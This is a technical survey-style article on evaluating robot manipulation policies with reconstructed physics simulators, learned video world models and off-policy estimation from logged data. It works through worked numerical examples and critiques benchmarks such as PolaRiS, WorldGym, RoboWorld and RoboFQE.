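2. Software represents the scene as a large number of flat, coloured, partly transparent discs, and adjusts them until images rendered from the discs match the video. This technique is called Gaussian splatting. Because the discs have positions in three dimensions, the software can render the scene from any angle, including a moving wrist.
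3. The software derives solid surfaces from the discs, and a physics engine uses these surfaces to calculate contact.
4. A separate scan of the robot goes through the same process, and the discs on each part of the arm move with the joints.
5. A generative model turns photographs of the objects into three-dimensional models. The software usually estimates their mass from a standard density.
6. The user puts the pieces together and defines success.

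A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and usually less than an hour in total.

Without further training, the policies' scores in the rebuilt scenes agreed too poorly with their real-world scores to rank the policies reliably. The researchers therefore collected about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes, with different objects and tasks, and briefly trained each policy on a mixture of these and its original data. They wanted the policies to get used to how the simulator looked without learning the test itself. Agreement improved after a few hundred training steps but declined if the training went on too long.

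The original version reported an average correlation of 0.9 from four policies. A peer-reviewed version from 2026, *POLARIS* by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, added a fifth policy and reported 0.83. It used 600 real attempts (20 for each policy in each of six scenes) and more than 93,000 simulated ones. For four of the policies, PolaRiS's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena's real trials at seven universities.

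These figures compare slightly different policies, because the ones in the simulator had the extra training and the ones on the real robots didn't. This is acceptable for ranking if the training affects every policy in much the same way. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scores match the real ranking much better than they match the real scores. The six scenes involve only rigid objects, because cloth, soft objects and complicated contact remain difficult to simulate.

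### Two benchmarks from 2026

X2Real has 44 simulated tasks that test abilities such as memory, precision and using two arms together. X Square Robot collects training demonstrations in one fixed setting and varies the objects, layouts and lighting in the evaluation to discourage developers from tuning a policy to the test. The company's strongest policy succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones.

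X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real progress scores for one policy, its own, across eight tasks. This shows that tasks which are hard for the policy in reality also tend to be hard for it in the simulator. Jain and colleagues report almost the same correlation for PolaRiS, 0.83, but they compared several policies in the same scene.

A high correlation between a policy's simulated and real success rates across tasks doesn't establish that the simulator can rank policies. Suppose one policy succeeds at three tasks 90%, 60% and 30% of the time in reality, and half as often in the simulator. Another succeeds 80%, 50% and 20% of the time in both. The correlation is 1 for each policy, yet the simulator ranks the worse policy higher on every task.

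The correlation of 0.84 also depends on giving partial credit. With success rates, it was 0.74. The correlation was 0.96 on the five easier tasks, but the policy rarely completed the three that needed precision in the simulator. It placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. If it missed the first time, the legs of the simulated glasses could fold, and the policy had not been trained on folded glasses.

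In another task, the policy had to put a spoon in a bowl. It succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, so the final outcomes agreed fairly well, but the individual grasps differed. The real robot picked up the spoon on its first try, while the simulated one needed about ten tries in the example that X Square Robot describes. The company saw the same pattern in nearly every attempt. For an engineer who wants to use the simulator to judge a single grasp, the number of tries is more relevant than the success rate.

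RoboDojo takes another approach and deliberately uses different tasks in simulation and reality, with 42 simulated and 18 real. The simulated tasks are for finding a policy's weaknesses quickly, while the real ones add sensor noise, motor errors and difficult contact on three types of robot. The highest success rate for any policy was 8.8% in simulation and 12.8% in reality. Expert human operators achieved 76% in simulation and 100% in reality, so the low scores don't mean the tasks were impossible.

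Ten policies appear in both the simulation and real-robot halves, and their published progress scores in the two have a correlation of about 0.70. Without π0.5, which ranked first in both, the correlation falls to about 0.47. InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation but second on the real robots. The MMRV is only about 0.045, slightly better than Simulator Y's, but this is because the real scores are all low, so even badly misordered policies differ little in score.

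It would be unfair to call these disagreements simulator errors, because Chen and colleagues didn't design the benchmark to measure agreement between simulated and real results, and they trained the policies separately for the simulated and real tasks. But anyone choosing a policy from the simulated leaderboard alone would have passed over the one that came second on the real tasks.

### Correcting simulated results with real trials

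An engineer who needs an actual success rate, and not only a ranking, can use a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Apurva Badithela and co-authors developed this approach for robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). The engineer runs the policy N times in the simulator from randomly chosen starting conditions. She then draws another n starting conditions in the same way and runs the policy from each of them both in the simulator and on the real robot. Her estimate is

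real success rate ≈ (average of the N simulated results) + (average of real result − simulated result over the n pairs)

Suppose the policy succeeds in 62% of 1,000 simulated attempts. She also runs 50 pairs:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 32 | 4 |
| Real failure | 1 | 13 |

The real robot succeeded 36 times (72%) and the simulated one 33 times (66%), an average difference of six points. Adding this difference to the simulated robot's overall success rate of 62% gives an estimate of 68%. The estimate is below 72% because it corrects for the 50 starting conditions, which happened to be slightly easier than average.

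The estimate is right on average no matter how poor the simulator is. If the simulator makes every policy look half as good as it is, the paired trials measure the shortfall and the second term adds it back. But this works only if the real trials are a fair sample of the same conditions. An engineer who ran her real trials on only the 50 tidiest layouts, for example, would get the wrong correction.

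A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise, though. In the example, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, compared with 12 from the 50 real trials alone. She would need about 93 real trials to do as well without the simulator. If the real and simulated results had differed in 15 of the 50 pairs instead of five, with the same totals, the margin would have been about 15 points, and she would have done better using only the real trials.

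Combining real and simulated results helps when the differences within pairs vary less than the real results do. With many simulated attempts and similar success rates in both settings, this requires a correlation above about 0.5 between the real and simulated results of individual attempts. To guard against an unreliable simulator, the engineer can multiply every simulated result in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1, choosing a smaller weight when the simulator is less reliable. With the best weight and unlimited simulated attempts, a correlation of ρ reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.3 would reduce it by only 9%, and a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it by 64%.

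Badithela and her co-authors tested two policies, including a further-trained version of π0, and reported needing 20% to 25% fewer real trials to get similarly tight bounds. By the simple formula, that saving corresponds to a correlation between 0.45 and 0.5, although they calculated their bounds differently. The saving is useful but far smaller than a correlation of 0.9 across policies might suggest.

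The two correlations can differ because a simulator may have the right average for every policy but produce failures on different attempts than the real robot does. Suppose a policy drops 20% of cups in both settings, but drops the heavy ones on the real robot and the shiny ones in the simulator. The simulator would rank policies well but be almost no help in predicting what would have happened to a particular cup. Restoring a simulated state to test whether another grip would have been better relies on the simulator matching the real robot on individual attempts, which a correlation between policies doesn't measure.

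### Whether agreement extends to a new policy

Researchers can measure how well a simulator's results agree with real-world results only for policies they have already run on real robots, but engineers mostly want simulators for policies they haven't yet run on one.

A simulator that models a cup accurately should also be accurate for a new policy, because the cup's weight doesn't depend on which policy lifts it. PolaRiS's rankings didn't depend on getting the physics exactly right. When Jain and colleagues randomly changed friction and mass by up to 20% and the controller settings by up to 10%, every policy scored lower, but the correlation with real results stayed at 0.76 or above.

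However, the five policies that Jain and colleagues tested are closely related. Four are versions of π0, Physical Intelligence's general-purpose policy: π0, an early copy from partway through its training, a variant that encodes actions differently, and its successor, π0.5. The fifth, built directly on a vision-language model called PaliGemma, is the least like the others, and it also had the worst simulated performance relative to its real performance. Jain and colleagues suspect that this is because PaliGemma wasn't trained on robot data, though one policy is weak evidence. The simulator still ranked the five fairly accurately, but a strong policy that transferred as badly could rank below weaker ones.

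A new policy may also be affected by a simulator error that didn't affect earlier policies. Suppose simulated cups have too much friction. The old policies all grip firmly, so they succeed as often in the simulator as in reality, and the simulator looks accurate. A new policy with a light grip succeeds 95% of the time in the simulator but drops half the cups in reality. Training the policy in the same simulator makes this more likely, because the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, just as it can exploit errors in a score. Varying the layouts between training and testing, as X Square Robot does, wouldn't reveal the problem if the friction is wrong in every layout.

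So the new policy needs some real trials of its own. Even 20 can expose a large error in the simulator's estimate. If the true success rate were 95%, as estimated, five or more failures in 20 trials would happen in about one in 400 tests. A smaller error is much harder to detect. A policy with a true success rate of 85% would fail three times in 20 on average, but a policy with a 95% rate would fail at least that often in about one test in 13.

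## Testing policies in learned video models

Building a scene for a physics simulator takes work, and cloth and soft objects are hard to simulate even with a lot of effort. A world model avoids both problems. It is a neural network that learns from recordings what tends to follow an action, and the kind used here predicts this as video. An engineer can give it one photograph of a kitchen counter and start testing a policy there, without specifying the weight of a cup or the friction of a shelf.

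### One generated attempt

A test usually goes like this:

1. The engineer supplies an instruction and a starting image, often a real photograph from each of the robot's cameras.
2. The policy takes both and proposes an action, or a short sequence of actions.
3. The world model takes the images so far and the proposed actions, and generates the next frames of video.
4. The policy receives the generated frames as if they had come from its cameras, and proposes its next actions. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until time runs out.
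5. A judge, usually a vision-language model, looks at the video and decides whether the robot accomplished the task.

The engineer repeats this from many starting images, and the share of successes is her estimate of the policy's success rate.

Most errors start in step 3. The world model may show the arm picking up a cup regardless of the proposed action, because in its training recordings an arm that reaches for a cup nearly always picks it up. It may also generate false contact, so that the cup rises even though the gripper closed a centimetre to its left. Only the first image is real, and mistakes in each frame become part of the input for the next, so they can build up until a cup changes shape or vanishes. In step 5, the judge can misread the video, as it can misread a real recording.

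Suppose a policy would succeed in 60 of 100 attempts on the real robot. The world model shows 12 of those successes as failures and two of the failures as successes, which leaves 50 apparent successes. The judge wrongly rejects five of those and wrongly accepts five apparent failures, so the reported rate is 50%. A second policy would succeed in only 20 attempts, but it moves in unfamiliar ways, and the world model shows 32 of its 80 failures as successes. If the other error rates stay the same, its reported rate is about 48%, almost equal to the first policy's, even though its real success rate is 40 points lower.

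Human review can't fix this, because a person watching the generated video can confirm that the generated cup is standing, but not that a real one would have stood. Unlike a physics simulator, a video model also has no stored state to check, so if the generated picture doesn't show whether a peg is fully seated, the reviewer can't find out from anything else in the model.

### WorldGym

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is an early system of this kind. Its video model trained on recordings from many tasks and several types of robot, according to Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, a third-party summary. To stop the model from ignoring actions, the researchers hid the actions during part of the training. The model can then make one prediction with the action and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them.

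The judge was GPT-4o. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which reuses the test, notes that WorldGym's released code gives the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each attempt, and that WorldGym called the judge five times per attempt. Repeated calls reduce random variation in the verdicts, but they can't show the judge what happened between those frames.

The researchers compared three policies on 17 tasks for which real results already existed, with ten real trials per task. Paper Notes gives these success rates:

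| Policy | Real robot | WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

WorldGym's estimates differ from the real results by only about three points on average, which is impressive for a system that starts from a single image. It also ranks the policies in the right order, but RT-1-X and Octo differ by just 1.5 points in the real trials. With 170 trials each, the margin of error is about six points either way, so these results can't establish which of the two is better. The stronger evidence for WorldGym is that it placed OpenVLA far ahead of both.

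Results for individual tasks agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.78. Some of the disagreement must come from the real results, since ten trials give only a very rough estimate of the success rate. But Quevedo and colleagues acknowledge that realistic object interactions are still difficult to generate.

### Gemini Robotics policies in Veo

The most thorough check against real robots is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). It uses a version of Veo 2, a general-purpose video generator, trained further on robot recordings. The model predicts what four cameras will show as a two-armed robot moves through a given sequence of poses. It generates all four views as one tiled picture, which helps keep them consistent.

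Researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in generated video and in matching trials on real robots. Including later tests, the study used more than 1,600 real trials. Each generated attempt lasted eight seconds. People judged the videos, so the results don't depend on an automated judge.

The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates correlated with the real ones but were consistently too low. As with Simulator X, an engineer could therefore use them to pick the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy was good enough.

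Choromanski and colleagues also tested scenes unlike the training data. They used an image editor to change the background, add a small or large toy as a distraction, or add a new object for the robot to handle. Then they recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the policy that had done best in the ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the background more and the new object most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. In the videos, the robot went for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, which suggested why new objects were hard. The simulator was less useful for comparing policies on new objects, because the policies all did badly and differed little.

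The researchers then used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour, which is hard to do safely with real robots. A language model helped select scenes in which the danger depends on both the instruction and what the cameras show. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors inside when told to close it. Both behaviours recurred when the researchers recreated the scenes with props.

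Searching for dangerous behaviours is probably a better use of a video model than estimating success rates. In both examples the danger comes from where the robot moves, and video models generate a robot's motion more reliably than they generate contact. A false alarm also leads to only one unnecessary test with props. But Choromanski and colleagues report examples but no rates, so it is unclear how many dangerous behaviours the simulator would miss, and passing the search doesn't show that a policy is safe.

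The simulator also made obvious mistakes, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

### What makes a video model useful for evaluation

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *GigaWorld-1* which properties of a video model predict how well it evaluates robot policies. They built WMBench, a benchmark of 2,989 real recordings across eight tasks. About half show people operating the robot, and the other half show policies succeeding or failing. More than 100 teams submitted video models to a related competition, and the researchers sampled 324,000 generated rollouts from the submissions. Each rollout is a short segment, and a complete attempt contains 20 to 30 of them, so the sample amounts to about 11,000 to 16,000 attempts.

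People compared each generated video of a complete attempt with the real attempt and scored it from 0 to 3. A video with the right outcome got 3 if it looked realistic and 2 if it didn't. A video with the wrong outcome got 1 if it looked realistic and 0 if it didn't. Ma and colleagues then calculated how well various automatic measures predicted a model's average score.

| Property of the generated video | Correlation with score |
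|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance from frame to frame | 0.88 |
| Perspective, lighting and overlap look plausible | 0.86 |
| The robot does what the instruction asks | 0.84 |
| Descriptions of the generated and real videos match | 0.11 |
| A vision-language model rates the contact as realistic | −0.11 |
| Surface textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| The background stays stable | −0.45 |

The last two figures are negative because a video in which nothing moves has perfectly stable textures and background but ignores every action, so it can't be used to evaluate a policy. Ma and colleagues explain the −0.11 differently, saying that current vision-language models can't judge physical realism reliably enough.

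The high figures at the top are harder to interpret because the score is higher for realistic video. A model that always produces realistic video and gets 60% of outcomes right averages 2.2, while one that always produces flawed video and gets 80% right averages 1.6, even though it predicts outcomes better. Visual measures are therefore bound to predict the score to some extent. The third row should also be read cautiously, since a model that showed every robot obeying its instruction would do well on that measure but never detect a failing policy.

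The controlled comparisons are more informative. One tested different ways of supplying the actions to the video model and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. With no action information, the model scored 0.16. It also scored 0.16 with cross-attention, which feeds in the actions separately from the image, so the actions had little effect on the generated motion. Drawing the gripper's planned position on a map aligned with the camera image, and feeding in the map with the image, raised the score to 0.35.

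In another comparison, Ma and colleagues measured drift over 40 seconds. The squared pixel error of SVD, a widely used video model, was about five times as large in the last eight seconds as in the first eight. They gave a different model a memory that permanently keeps the first frame, along with a condensed record of later ones, which cut its error by more than half in every eight-second interval. Model size mattered less than they expected, with a 22-billion-parameter model doing slightly worse than a 5-billion-parameter one. The best of the existing models had trained on robot and driving videos.

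They also trained a vision-language model to replace the human scorers, and describe its agreement with people as near-perfect. The model matched the human score for 88% of videos and came within one point for 99%. However, a one-point difference can mean disagreement about whether the outcome was right, because a score of 1 marks a wrong outcome and a score of 2 marks a right one.

### RoboWorld

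Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, tried to reduce drift through training. A video model is normally trained on real earlier frames, but in use it receives its own imperfect frames, which it has not been trained to handle.

Training the model on frames it generated itself is the obvious remedy, but it breaks the link between action and result. For example, a recording might show an arm pushing a block to the left, while in the model's own version of the earlier frames, the block has slipped out of reach. If the model is still trained to predict the recorded next frame, it learns to move a block that the arm isn't touching. Jeon and colleagues found that models trained this way produced plausible videos but followed the actions less well.

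These video models generate each frame by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The method, Step Forcing, adds noise to the real earlier frames and has the model remove only one stage of it. The resulting frames contain some of the model's own errors but stay close to the recording. Training randomly skips this stage in some cases and uses the noisy real frames, which preserves the recorded link between action and result. Removing either part of the method made the generated wrist-camera videos less like real ones.

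RoboWorld also tries to keep the remaining generation errors from affecting the policy's score. If a robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes from the video, a judge that can only answer yes or no will count the attempt as a failure. RoboWorld's judge, GPT-4o, instead scores progress from 0 to 5, so the policy keeps credit for whatever it achieved before the video broke down. GPT-4o checks for generation errors in the wrist camera's view, where they are most obvious, and assesses progress only from the two fixed cameras.

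This is fairer, but the judge still has no evidence of what the robot would have done next, just as with an attempt that ran out of time. If a clumsy policy makes the video break down more often, some of its failures may not show up in the score.

In RoboWorld, Jeon and colleagues ran eight policies from the starting images of RoboArena, an evaluation spread across seven universities, and generated 4,186 attempts of 30 seconds each. The scores correlated with RoboArena's real results at 0.989. Even with only eight policies, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.94 to 0.998. Progress scores ranked the policies slightly better than yes-or-no verdicts, with a rank correlation of 0.970 against 0.922, a gap about as large as two swaps between neighbouring policies would produce. RoboWorld also supplied actions through cross-attention, which had barely worked for Ma and colleagues,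 so the best way to supply them probably depends on the rest of the system.

The researchers also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a disaster site, and again found a correlation of 0.970. But they compared these scores with RoboArena's original results, not with real trials in such places. A video model whose predictions were unaffected by the new surroundings could produce the same correlation.

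### Learning from recorded outcomes

Using a video model to predict an action's outcome is somewhat circular, because the model learned to make such predictions from recorded outcomes. It should be most reliable for actions like those in the recordings, but engineers most need an evaluation when a policy does something new or when they worry about a failure that has rarely happened.

Developers reply that the physical world doesn't change with the policy or task. A cup falls the same way whichever policy drops it, so a model can learn about falling from one robot and apply what it learned to another. Large video models have also learned from huge numbers of ordinary videos, and developers can add recordings of failed attempts.

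Some evidence supports testing policies in learned video models. The Veo simulator predicted the effect of objects that were missing from the policies' training data. RoboWorld's video model was trained on one collection of recordings and then ranked policies in scenes from another, although both collections used the same type of robot. *Accelerating robot policy evaluation*, a study by the video-generation company Runway of its own model, reports a correlation of 0.95 for eight policies on RoboArena tasks, with about ten people grading each video. *World-Gymnast*, a 2026 paper, describes policies that trained inside WorldGym and then did better on real robots than policies trained only to imitate demonstrations. Training is a more demanding test of a video model than ranking, because a policy trained in a faulty model can learn to exploit the faults.

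An early version of WorldGym provides the clearest evidence on the other side. It used LIBERO, a physics simulator, in place of the real world and added random noise to the OpenVLA policy's actions. The unaltered policy had produced some of the video model's training data, but the noisy versions made movements that were not in the training data. The first row of the table averages the results for four groups of tasks.

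| OpenVLA's actions | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67% | 42% |
| A little noise | 9% | 50% |
| More noise | 6% | 28% |
| A lot of noise | 0% | 12% |

The video model ranked the three noisy policies correctly, as its developers pointed out, but it greatly overestimated all their success rates and put the policy with a little noise above the unaltered one. The margins of error are wide enough that this reversal could be chance, but the jump from 9% to 50% is much harder to explain that way. The model also underestimated the familiar policy while overestimating the unfamiliar ones, so scaling up its figures to match the familiar policy would have given the slightly noisy one a success rate of nearly 80%.

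Newer video models may well do better on this test, but the concern remains. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, an October 2026 survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. Adding failures to the training data may not be enough. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* argues that current designs struggle to learn the effects of actions even with such data, and proposes a design that gives actions a more central role.

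Rare failures are the hardest case. In a collection the size of WMBench, a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts would appear about three times, and one that only a new policy causes wouldn't appear at all. The engineer could generate a million attempts and get a very precise failure rate, but the estimate for these failures would still be based on very few real recordings, if any.

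## Estimating a policy's value from logged data

An engineer can estimate a policy's success rate directly from recorded attempts, without using a learned video model to generate new ones. The policy she wants to judge is called the target policy, and the policy or people that produced the log are called the behaviour policy. Estimating the target policy's value from the behaviour policy's data is called off-policy evaluation. The target policy never controls the robot, and the engineer only has to find out which action it would propose in each recorded situation.

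### Reweighting recorded attempts

Suppose an operator placed a cup 1,000 times and tossed a coin before each attempt to choose the grip. The body grip succeeded in 450 of 500 attempts and the rim grip in 300 of 500, so the overall success rate is 75%. The target policy would use the body grip 90% of the time, so the log has too few body-grip attempts and too many rim-grip attempts to represent it. The engineer can correct for this by counting each body-grip attempt 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each rim-grip attempt 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. Her estimate of the target policy's success rate is then (450 × 1.8 + 300 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 87%.

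This method is importance sampling. For an attempt with H steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = [π(a₁|o₁) / b(a₁|o₁)] × … × [π(a_H|o_H) / b(a_H|o_H)]

Here π(a|o) is the probability that the target policy takes action a after observation o, and b(a|o) is the same probability for the behaviour policy. With n logged attempts, the estimate is

estimated value = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

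where Gᵢ is the return of attempt i. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are right and the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy might take.

An estimate that is right on average is little help when a task has many steps. Suppose the behaviour policy picks each of two actions half the time at each of 20 steps, and the target policy picks one of them 90% of the time. A log with the target policy's preferred action at all 20 steps has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. Such a log turns up about once in a million, yet the target policy would produce that sequence in 12% of its own attempts. A typical log, with ten matches, has a weight of about 0.00004.

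Suppose every attempt succeeds whatever the robot does, so the correct estimate is 100%. With 1,000 logs, there is about an 82% chance that none has 18 or more matches, and in that case the estimate averages only 32%. A single log with 18 or more matches adds at least 157 percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, but a few logs still largely determine it.

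Zhang and Jiang (2024) note in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the number of steps unless the two policies choose actions in very similar proportions. Even small differences matter in a long task. If the target policy picked its preferred action only 55% of the time, 1,000 logs of 500 steps would be about as informative as seven trials of the target policy, by a common rule of thumb. A robot that receives 50 commands a second completes 500 steps in ten seconds.

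Engineers often can't calculate the weights because they don't know how likely a human operator was to choose the recorded action, such as moving a joystick slightly to the left. If the target policy always proposes the same action for a given image, that action will almost never match the recorded one exactly, so nearly every weight is zero.

### Adding a model of the outcomes

Doubly robust estimation reduces the variance by combining the weights with a model. Nan Jiang and Lihong Li extended it to tasks with many steps in 2016. The engineer first fits a model, Q̂(o, a), that predicts the return of each action, then uses the weighted log only to correct the model's errors. For a task with one step, the estimate is the average over all logged attempts of

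V̂(o) + w × (G − Q̂(o, a))

where V̂(o) is the model's prediction averaged over the actions that the target policy might take.

Suppose the model predicts that the body grip succeeds 80% of the time and the rim grip 70%. For a policy that uses the body grip 90% of the time, the model's uncorrected estimate is 79%. In the log, the body grip does 10 points better than predicted and the rim grip 10 points worse. The average correction is 0.5 × 1.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 8 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 87%. Engineers do much the same thing when they correct simulated success rates with a few real trials.

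The estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right, which is why the method is called "doubly robust". If the model had correctly predicted 90% and 60%, the corrections would average zero whatever the weights. If both are wrong, the estimate is wrong too. For example, an engineer who used the same faulty model and believed that the operator chose the body grip 60% of the time would use weights of 1.5 and 0.25 and get about 85%.

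For longer tasks, she works backwards from the last step and applies a correction at each one:

Vₜ = V̂(oₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(oₜ, aₜ))

Here ρₜ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step t, and rₜ is the reward. A good model keeps the corrections small. But the ratios still multiply from step to step, so a poor model brings back much of the variance.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation does without the weights. It learns the target policy's action value, Q, as follows:

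1. The engineer splits each logged attempt into steps. Each step contains an observation, the action taken and the next observation, and the last step also has a success label of 1 or 0.
2. She starts with a neural network whose predictions of Q are arbitrary, and makes a frozen copy of it.
3. She sets a training target for each step. For the last step, it is the success label. For any other step, she finds the action a′ that the target policy would take after the next observation o′, and the training target is γ times the frozen copy's prediction of Q(o′, a′).
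4. She trains the network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and these training targets.
5. She replaces the frozen copy with the improved network and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.
6. She finds the target policy's first action for each recorded starting observation, and averages the network's predictions for those actions.

The method can evaluate combinations of actions that nobody tried. Suppose some operators gripped the cup by its body and placed it quickly, while others gripped the rim and placed it slowly. The body grip holds the cup firmly 90% of the time and the rim grip 60%; otherwise, the cup falls. A firmly held cup survives a quick placement 70% of the time and a slow one 95%. The success rates in the log are therefore 63% for the first group and 57% for the second.

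The target policy would grip the body and place the cup slowly. No attempt in this log does both, so importance sampling gives every attempt a weight of zero. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates from the rim-grip attempts that placing a firmly held cup slowly has a value of 0.95, and from the other attempts that the body grip leads to a firmly held cup with probability 0.9. Its estimate of the policy's value is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, which is correct.

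The 0.95 applies after a body grip only because "firmly held" describes everything that matters for the placement. If a cup gripped by the rim hung lower, and a slow placement worked only for cups that hang low, the 0.95 would not apply after a body grip. As Zhang and Jiang explain, fitted Q-evaluation requires the log to cover the states that the target policy would visit, while importance sampling requires it to cover whole sequences of actions. But the estimate from fitted Q-evaluation also depends on how well the network fits.

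### Ranking grasping policies in 2019

In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) aimed only to rank policies, not to estimate each one's success rate. They considered policies that choose the action with the highest learned Q-value. They called an action "feasible" if the best possible policy could still succeed after it, and "catastrophic" if even that policy would certainly fail. Every action in a successful attempt must have been feasible. A failed attempt doesn't show which action caused the failure, so its actions stay unlabelled.

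The version that did best on the real robot, called SoftOPC, gives each policy this score:

score = average Q over actions from successful attempts − average Q over all recorded actions

A policy gets a high score if its Q-function gives clearly higher values to actions known to be feasible. The score has no natural units, so an engineer can't read a success rate from it.

The researchers tried this with 15 models for an arm that picked objects from a bin using camera images. The models' real success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. Scores calculated from 4,000 logged attempts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success. Temporal-difference error, the usual training loss for a Q-function, had a correlation of only 0.48. The positive sign also suggests that models with larger errors tended to grasp better, whereas a useful error measure would be lower for better models.

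In the blog post *Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan (2019) gives two assumptions behind the method: every attempt ends in success or failure, and chance plays no part in how the state changes. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), a reviewer thought that either random dynamics or more detailed rewards would break the method. The real arm was presumably not free of chance, so the worry about random dynamics seems too strong, but it has some support from a toy decision problem. There, SoftOPC's rank correlation fell from 0.51 without randomness to 0.39 when random actions replaced 40% of the policy's choices, and to 0.20 when they replaced 80%.

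Irpan and colleagues also prove that a policy succeeds at least

1 − T(ε + c)

of the time over T steps, where ε is its average chance per step of making its first catastrophic choice and c is the largest chance that bad luck ruins a feasible action. If ε + c is 1%, the guarantee is 80% for 20 steps and nothing at all for 100. The method also requires a policy that has a Q-function, and many newer policies learn only to imitate demonstrations and have none.

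### RoboFQE

In their October preprint *RoboFQE*, Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) applied fitted Q-evaluation to policies that work from camera images. They chose it partly because robot logs rarely record the behaviour policy's probabilities, which importance sampling and doubly robust estimation need. Their Q network builds on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. Robot logs often lack success labels too, so they used a vision-language model called the Large Reward Model to judge success from the final image of each attempt.

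The first tests used four suites from the LIBERO benchmark, each with ten simulated tasks. The log for each suite contained 500 human demonstrations and 250 attempts by partly trained policies. Deng and colleagues compared RoboFQE with three video models that they had trained further on the same logs. The table gives each method's error as a percentage of the target policy's true discounted return.

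| Suite and step limit | True success rate | RoboFQE | Cosmos 2.5-AC | Ctrl-World | WorldGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, 220 | 84% | 3.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 24.2% |
| Object, 280 | 80% | 4.6% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal, 300 | 77% | 2.3% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 50.0% |
| Long, 520 | 43% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 58.8% | 69.2% |

RoboFQE was the most accurate on every suite, but its errors are probably less certain than they look. The true returns come from 200 simulated attempts per policy. Chance variation in the number of successes alone makes those returns uncertain by roughly 6% on Spatial and 16% on Long, more than RoboFQE's reported errors.

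Part of the video models' error on Long may come from timing, because the discount factor of 0.99 reduces the return from later successes. The true return on Long was 0.029, so an average success contributed about 0.067, equivalent to finishing near step 270. A video model that showed every success 70 steps late would be off by about 50% even if it got the success rate right. But timing doesn't explain all of the error, since WorldGym's estimates for four policies on Long correlated negatively with their true success rates.

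A second benchmark, CALVIN, avoids the timing problem because the researchers used no discounting there. The robot attempts five tasks in a row, and its score is the number it completes before the first failure. The policy completed 4.32 tasks on average. RoboFQE estimated 3.61, while the three video models estimated between 1.04 and 1.59. RoboFQE was almost exact for the first task (95% against a true 96%), but it estimated a 54% chance of completing all five, when the true figure was 76%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the log containing few examples of the situations in which the later tasks begin. Two of the video models were also accurate for the first task, but all three gave estimates that were far too low from the second onwards, because each new task started from frames they had generated.

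The researchers then tested three policies on a real low-cost arm that stacked coloured blocks. The log held 150 demonstrations and 100 attempts by a fourth policy. The three policies had true success rates of 33.0%, 58.5% and 81.0%. RoboFQE's average error was 7.5% of the true rate, compared with 10.3% for Ctrl-World, 17.8% for WorldGym and 24.5% for Cosmos 2.5-AC. The figures come from three training runs, with a reported spread of 5.0 points for RoboFQE and 10.2 for Ctrl-World, so RoboFQE's lead over Ctrl-World could be due to chance.

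The automatic success labels were right for 83.3% of the 250 logged attempts, so about 42 were wrong. RoboFQE could still do well if wrongly accepted failures and wrongly rejected successes roughly cancelled out. It also helps that all target policies share one set of labels. Because the target policies are never run, one that would fail in ways the detector can't recognize gets no extra credit for those failures.

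RoboFQE's main weakness is in evaluating target policies that act unlike anything in the log. Deng and colleagues tested it on a policy that moved at random and never succeeded. On Spatial, RoboFQE estimated this policy's return at between about 0.18 and 0.25, depending on the task, which put it among the trained policies. RoboFQE's errors also rose, to between 19% and 31% on the four suites, when the log contained only human demonstrations, because the network had been trained on very few failed attempts.

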